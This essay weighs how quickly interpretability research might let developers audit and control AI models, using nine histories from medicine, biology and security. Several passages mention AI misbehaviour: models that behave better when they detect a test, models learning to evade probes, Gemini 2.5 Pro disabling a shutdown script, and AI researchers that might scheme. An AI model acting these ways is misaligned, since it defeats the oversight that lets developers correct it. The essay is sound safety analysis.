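If the audit finds half of all such faults, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has one from 10% to about 5%. If it finds 80%, the chance falls to about 2%. To bring it down to one in 1,000, the audit would have to find about 99%. Nobody knows what share of naturally arising faults any current tool finds, and trials with deliberately corrupted models can only suggest an answer.

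This is also the fairest way to judge Amodei's forecasts from April 2025. He bet that an "MRI for AI" would arrive within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic a nearer goal of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He based his optimism partly on the new work on circuits and partly on an exercise in which one team hid a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

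By December 2026 Anthropic was using such tools in audits of its leading models, and AI agents could find a planted fault without the training data. But nobody has shown that the tools detect *most* problems, and the natural language autoencoder missed signs of test awareness that were visible in the model's own writing, so the nearer goal looks unlikely to be met on time. The longer-term forecast could still come true, though probably with tools unlike those that made Amodei optimistic. Anthropic's recent gains have come mainly from better readouts, and its team no longer prioritizes explaining circuits completely.

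## What separated fast control from slow control

People often forecast how soon interpretability will give developers control over whole models by comparing it to one older science, and the forecast depends heavily on which science they pick. Among the nine histories, control came six years after the explanation in one case and about 60 years after it in another. In three others, control came before the explanation.

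Microscopes and the medicine that grew out of them take up two rows in the table below. For diseases, "control" means the first treatment that clearly worked, even if it had serious side effects.

| Case | Starting point | Time to an accepted explanation | From explanation to control | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagrams | Worm connectome, 1986 | None after 40 years | None | Missing data on signal strengths and chemical signals |
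| Brain scanning | Functional MRI, 1990 | Partial after 36 years | None over mental illness | Coarse, indirect signal and small samples |
| Simulated brains | Blue Brain, 2005 | None by its end in 2024 | None | No behaviour to check the simulation against |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Population vector, 1986 | Still in dispute | Control came first, after 20 years (cursor) to almost 40 (conversation) | Access to living patients |
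| Psychiatric drugs | Chlorpromazine, 1952 | None for schizophrenia | Partial control came first, within a few years | Vague target and slow feedback |
| Microscopes and tuberculosis | Leeuwenhoek sees bacteria, 1676 | About 200 years | About 60 years | Poor lenses, then no drug that spared the patient |
| Sickle cell disease | Herrick describes a case, 1910 | 47 years | 41 years (hydroxyurea); gene editing took 66 | No safe way to intervene |
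| Recombinant DNA | Double helix, 1953 | 13 years (genetic code) | 16 years (insulin) | No precise way to cut DNA until 1970 |
| Protein structures | Structure of the target protein | The structure is the explanation | 6 years (HIV protease) to 31 (KRAS) | Finding a molecule that binds, and a target that matters |
| Malware | A company reports Stuxnet, 2010 | 5 months | Detection came first, after 26 days | Knowing what the code was meant to sabotage |

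### Five possible causes

How easily and precisely researchers could intervene explains the speed of control in several rows of the table. Bacteria were making human insulin eight years after the first sequence-specific restriction enzyme, while sickle cell patients waited decades for a tool that could edit their blood cells. But Blue Brain's researchers could alter any simulated neuron and still got no control over a real brain, and chlorpromazine worked despite being a crude intervention.

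Artificial networks do better in this respect than any living system. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that runs interpretability studies by itself. The system switched off one attention head in Pythia-1B, a small language model, and the model's accuracy on questions about what a mistaken person believes fell from 86% to 34%. The model still answered 71% of questions about the actual facts correctly. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose only from 7.96 to 8.05.

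The best evidence that quick feedback helps comes from deep brain stimulation. It is an established treatment for Parkinson's disease, where doctors see results quickly, but not for depression, where results take longer to appear. Sickle cell disease is a counterexample, since researchers could watch red cells bend under a microscope but had no good treatment for decades. Feedback also has to concern the right outcome. The Alzheimer's drug verubecestat hit its target, but its developers could not tell from that whether patients would improve. Similarly, AI developers get test results within minutes but may need much longer to learn how a model behaves when it doesn't classify its situation as a test.

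A measurable goal helped the teams that made insulin and decoded speech, and the lack of one hurt psychiatry and the effort to simulate a brain. But a measurable goal wasn't enough for fast control of tuberculosis, where everyone knew which bacterium they had to kill. In neural networks, some faults are easier to measure than others. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic. OpenAI noticed the problem in the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit. Nobody has an equally clear measure of whether a model would seek power if it had the chance.

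Some sciences also had the advantage of studying parts that keep their function in a new setting. A human gene can work in a bacterium, and captopril's designers could use what was known about a different enzyme. Brain-computer interfaces succeeded without this advantage, since engineers train a new decoder for each patient. Neural networks have it only in part. Different language models seem to share many features, but an explanation of how Chinchilla does one task held up less well when the task's format changed.

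The last candidate explanation, that the target stays still, fits the table worst. The sickle cell mutation hasn't changed since 1910, yet control took almost 90 years. HIV mutates constantly, yet doctors found drug combinations that suppress it. Brain signals drift, so engineers retrain the decoder. A neural network can be a very still target or a very unstable one. A stored copy of a model never changes, but developers soon replace it, and a model trained against a probe may learn to evade it.

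No single cause explains every case in the table. The pair that fits best is a safe way to change the system and a quick test of the outcome people care about. The teams behind insulin and the brain-computer interfaces had both. Doctors treating tuberculosis and sickle cell disease lacked a safe way to intervene for decades, and psychiatrists lack a quick test. Chlorpromazine is an exception. Doctors needed weeks to judge it, but it still spread quickly, perhaps because its effects were so large. Interpretability researchers can change models safely but lack a quick test for the faults that worry them most.

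### How far nine cases can be trusted

With five causes and nine cases, a lucky match is quite likely. Suppose someone sorts the nine histories into fast and slow, and a completely irrelevant cause is present or absent in each of them like the toss of a coin. It can agree with the sorting in all nine cases in one way, in exactly eight in nine ways and in exactly seven in 36 ways. The chance that it agrees in at least seven is therefore

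(1 + 9 + 36) / 2⁹ = 46 / 512 ≈ 0.09

With five irrelevant causes, the chance that at least one fits the table this well is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38%. Anyone who combines causes after seeing the table has even more chances of finding a good fit by luck, so the best-fitting pair is only a hypothesis.

The cases also overlap. Five of the nine concern the brain, and recombinant bacteria often supply the proteins that crystallographers study. If the outcomes of n cases have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

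n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With nine cases and a correlation of 0.3, that is 9 / 3.4, or fewer than three. Nobody can get a useful base rate from three cases.

People also remember cases because they turned out strikingly well or badly. To encourage discouraged colleagues, Potts lists fields that were once considered irrelevant but came to matter: theoretical physics, number theory, information theory and neural networks. The list omits neglected fields that came to nothing, so it can't show how often such fields succeed. The Human Brain Project is famous because it turned out badly, but modest projects that failed quietly are left out of such lists.

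Start dates are just as easy to choose to suit an argument. Streptomycin took about 270 years if we count from Leeuwenhoek's discovery of bacteria, or about 60 if we count from Koch in 1882. Interpretability was useful immediately if we count from 2013. Potts points out that Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way that year to see what an image network responds to, and used it to find one of the best image classifiers of the time.

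Comparisons within one field are more trustworthy than comparisons across the whole table. Parkinson's disease and depression differ in many ways, but the attempts to treat them involved much the same electrodes and surgeons, in much the same decade.

### Planned research and curiosity

Many of the advances in the table began with people who weren't looking for a treatment, which is why some researchers dislike the turn towards practical interpretability. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the comment about Newton and Darwin under Google DeepMind's announcement. He objects to choosing projects by their possible benefits within ten years, and wants more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. Another commenter replied that curiosity was also a main cause of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about. Ngo answered that deep learning succeeded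 partly because researchers postponed trying to understand cognition and pursued measurable scores instead.

*What just happened?*, a 2026 essay on the history of AI safety, gives another reason to distrust research plans based on expected impact. The future could go so many ways that a researcher can imagine how almost any project might help. Some safety researchers worked on WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the internet, because they thought a model that looks things up would be more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which drew billions of dollars into AI development.

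Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, argues from the history of glass. Around 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were making spectacles, which were very useful. In 1609 Galileo improved the new spyglass from threefold to twentyfold magnification and showed Venice's senators ships that were still hours away, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, which had no obvious practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that this wasn't idle curiosity, because Galileo had long been wrestling with whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the post. The revised story supports research on important questions even when it has no obvious use, but not research on whatever happens to be interesting.

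Google DeepMind's team concedes that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and wants part of the field to do it. But the team thinks interpretability researchers already favour such work too much because they enjoy it. Its own rule is to look for a good sign within about two weeks that a direction is working.

One example shows why the team insists on trying simple methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, which looks like an attempt to survive. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected the model was merely confused, because it couldn't both finish its task and allow the shutdown. When the team stated clearly in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

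The two sides are closer than they sound. DeepMind describes Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, as mostly following its curiosity about a model's odd behaviour and using measurable tasks as a final check. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the goal of fully understanding networks because researchers can measure progress towards it. In 2022, researchers used 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, to explain one simple behaviour of a small language model. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though only in models it trained specially to be easy to read. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far, which Gao sees as room for progress. A commenter considers full understanding unattainable because it would require ruling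 out hidden structure anywhere in the model.

These histories partly support both basic and goal-directed research. Nobody discovered restriction enzymes or the protective effect of fetal haemoglobin in order to sell a treatment, but the people who turned these discoveries into treatments had a narrow goal and a way to measure success. Going from discovery to treatment took 12 years for restriction enzymes and about 50 for fetal haemoglobin, which hydroxyurea raises. A researcher who expects very powerful AI within a few years therefore has good reason to work with existing discoveries.

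### A natural science of artificial things

Philosophers have asked what kind of science interpretability is, because the answer affects which histories it should resemble. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that people should study a sufficiently complex network as biologists study an organism, by breaking it into working parts and experimenting on them. They accept that this takes more time and labour than explaining single decisions, but expect better prediction and control in return. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When somebody stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this error, but researchers could explain it once they found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

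Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability "The Strange Science". Physicists observe nature and look for equations that describe it, whereas interpretability researchers start with the equations and experiment to find out what they do. They can observe a network exactly and repeat their experiments perfectly, but they still don't understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the whole field depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise to new cases. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

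The fast histories in the table had compact explanations, such as a list of 64 triplets. If a model's honesty instead depends on thousands of small influences, as schizophrenia does, better access and more time may not produce an explanation simple enough for a person to grasp.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful, but about a different kind of explanation, a theory of how training shapes a network, which they call learning mechanics. They compare this theory to physics and interpretability to biology. They think the obstacle is complexity, not opacity, since researchers can measure everything about training. As evidence that a theory is emerging, they cite simple laws that predict how a model's performance improves with its size and data, and methods for transferring training settings from small models to large ones.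 Such a theory might also explain why separate networks form similar features, much as evolution explains why animals share organs.

They reply to sceptics that major sciences usually took at least several decades, and that people built steam engines before they had thermodynamics. Both points are fair, but a theory of this kind would mostly predict averages. An engineer can use thermodynamics to work out how efficient an engine can be, but not whether a particular boiler has a crack. A developer who has to certify one model needs to know whether that particular model has a flaw.

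### Months instead of decades

Sickle cell haemoglobin was the same in 2023 as in 1957, so what researchers had learned about it stayed true while they waited for gene editing. AI developers replace their models within months. Suppose it takes two years to explain a model, a new one appears every six months, and 80% of the explanation carries over each time. When the explanation is finished, about 41% of it (0.8⁴) applies to the current model. Biologists also had no deadline like the one Amodei sets for interpretability, which is to succeed before models reach "an overwhelming level of power".

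AI systems that do the research themselves might close the gap. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set teams of five AI agents to work on ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again for up to 48 hours. The score for each test was

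share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

so a model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, at about $4 an hour in computing fees against $150 for a person. On deception they closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human ideas, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The fixes also worked on a hidden test and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

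Chen and colleagues point out that the contest was uneven. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. More importantly, the agents were trying to fix faults that people already knew how to measure. When the agents optimised for only one test of a fault, the improvement did not generalise.

Explaining a network is harder to automate. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 small networks with known circuits and asked what each part did. The best agent chose the right one of five labels for 79% of the parts, though always choosing the most common label would have scored 44%. When the agents had to describe each part in words, the best average score was 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually formed sensible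 hypotheses but planned incomplete tests or wrote faulty code.

Khan and colleagues avoided a famous circuit because an agent might remember the published answer instead of working it out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) likewise warns against judging agents by whether they reproduce what human experts found.

Agents can also make discoveries. Wang and colleagues' system trained one model to be careless about laboratory safety, kept only its safe answers and trained a second model on them. The second model gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of test questions, compared with 18.3% for one trained on safe answers from a normal model. Developers who screen training data by reading it would miss this effect.

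How much such agents shorten the wait depends on what they can't speed up. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If running experiments is 80% of the work and agents make it 50 times faster, research as a whole goes 4.6 times faster. A delay of 16 years, like the one between the genetic code and insulin, would shrink to three and a half. The remaining 20% includes deciding what to measure and judging whether a result is true. *Can we safely automate alignment research* identifies that judgement as a central difficulty, along with the possibility that the AIs doing the research are scheming. AI also speeds up the development of new models, so explanations could still arrive too late.

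Automated research therefore closes much of the gap for known, measurable faults, but there is much less evidence from 2026 that it helps determine whether a model is hiding something.

### People and drugs that nobody fully understands

*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* objects that all this applies a double standard. Society gives people dangerous jobs based on their behaviour, without scanning their brains, and doctors prescribe lithium and administer anaesthetics without knowing exactly how they work. The paper proposes judging every method by how well it predicts a model's behaviour, in four increasingly difficult settings. In a pilot with a small Google model, a probe had an error score of 0.501 on unfamiliar data, no better than chance, while predictions based on the model's outward behaviour scored 0.104 (lower is better).

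The objection is right about control, since psychiatrists, engineers and antivirus companies all achieved some control before they had an explanation. The objection also weakens Amodei's claim that people's lack of understanding of AI is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

It is less convincing about certification. A model might detect a test and behave better during it, which a lithium tablet can't do in a clinical trial. People can deceive an examiner too, but examiners have long experience of how people lie, and a mistake about one applicant usually lets in only one bad employee. Suppose 1% of applicants are dishonest in a way that interviews miss. A company that hires 1,000 people can expect about ten dishonest employees among honest colleagues. If the same 1% applies to models and the company runs 1,000 copies of one model, there is a 99% chance that none is dishonest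 and a 1% chance that all of them are.

Besides interviewing people, employers audit accounts and limit what one person can do without a second signature. Developers can restrict a model in similar ways, no matter how little they understand it. Potts considers interpretability critical but, if personally responsible for assessing a model's risks, would in the near term rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave. Potts would also invest in interpretability for the time when those tests begin to fail.
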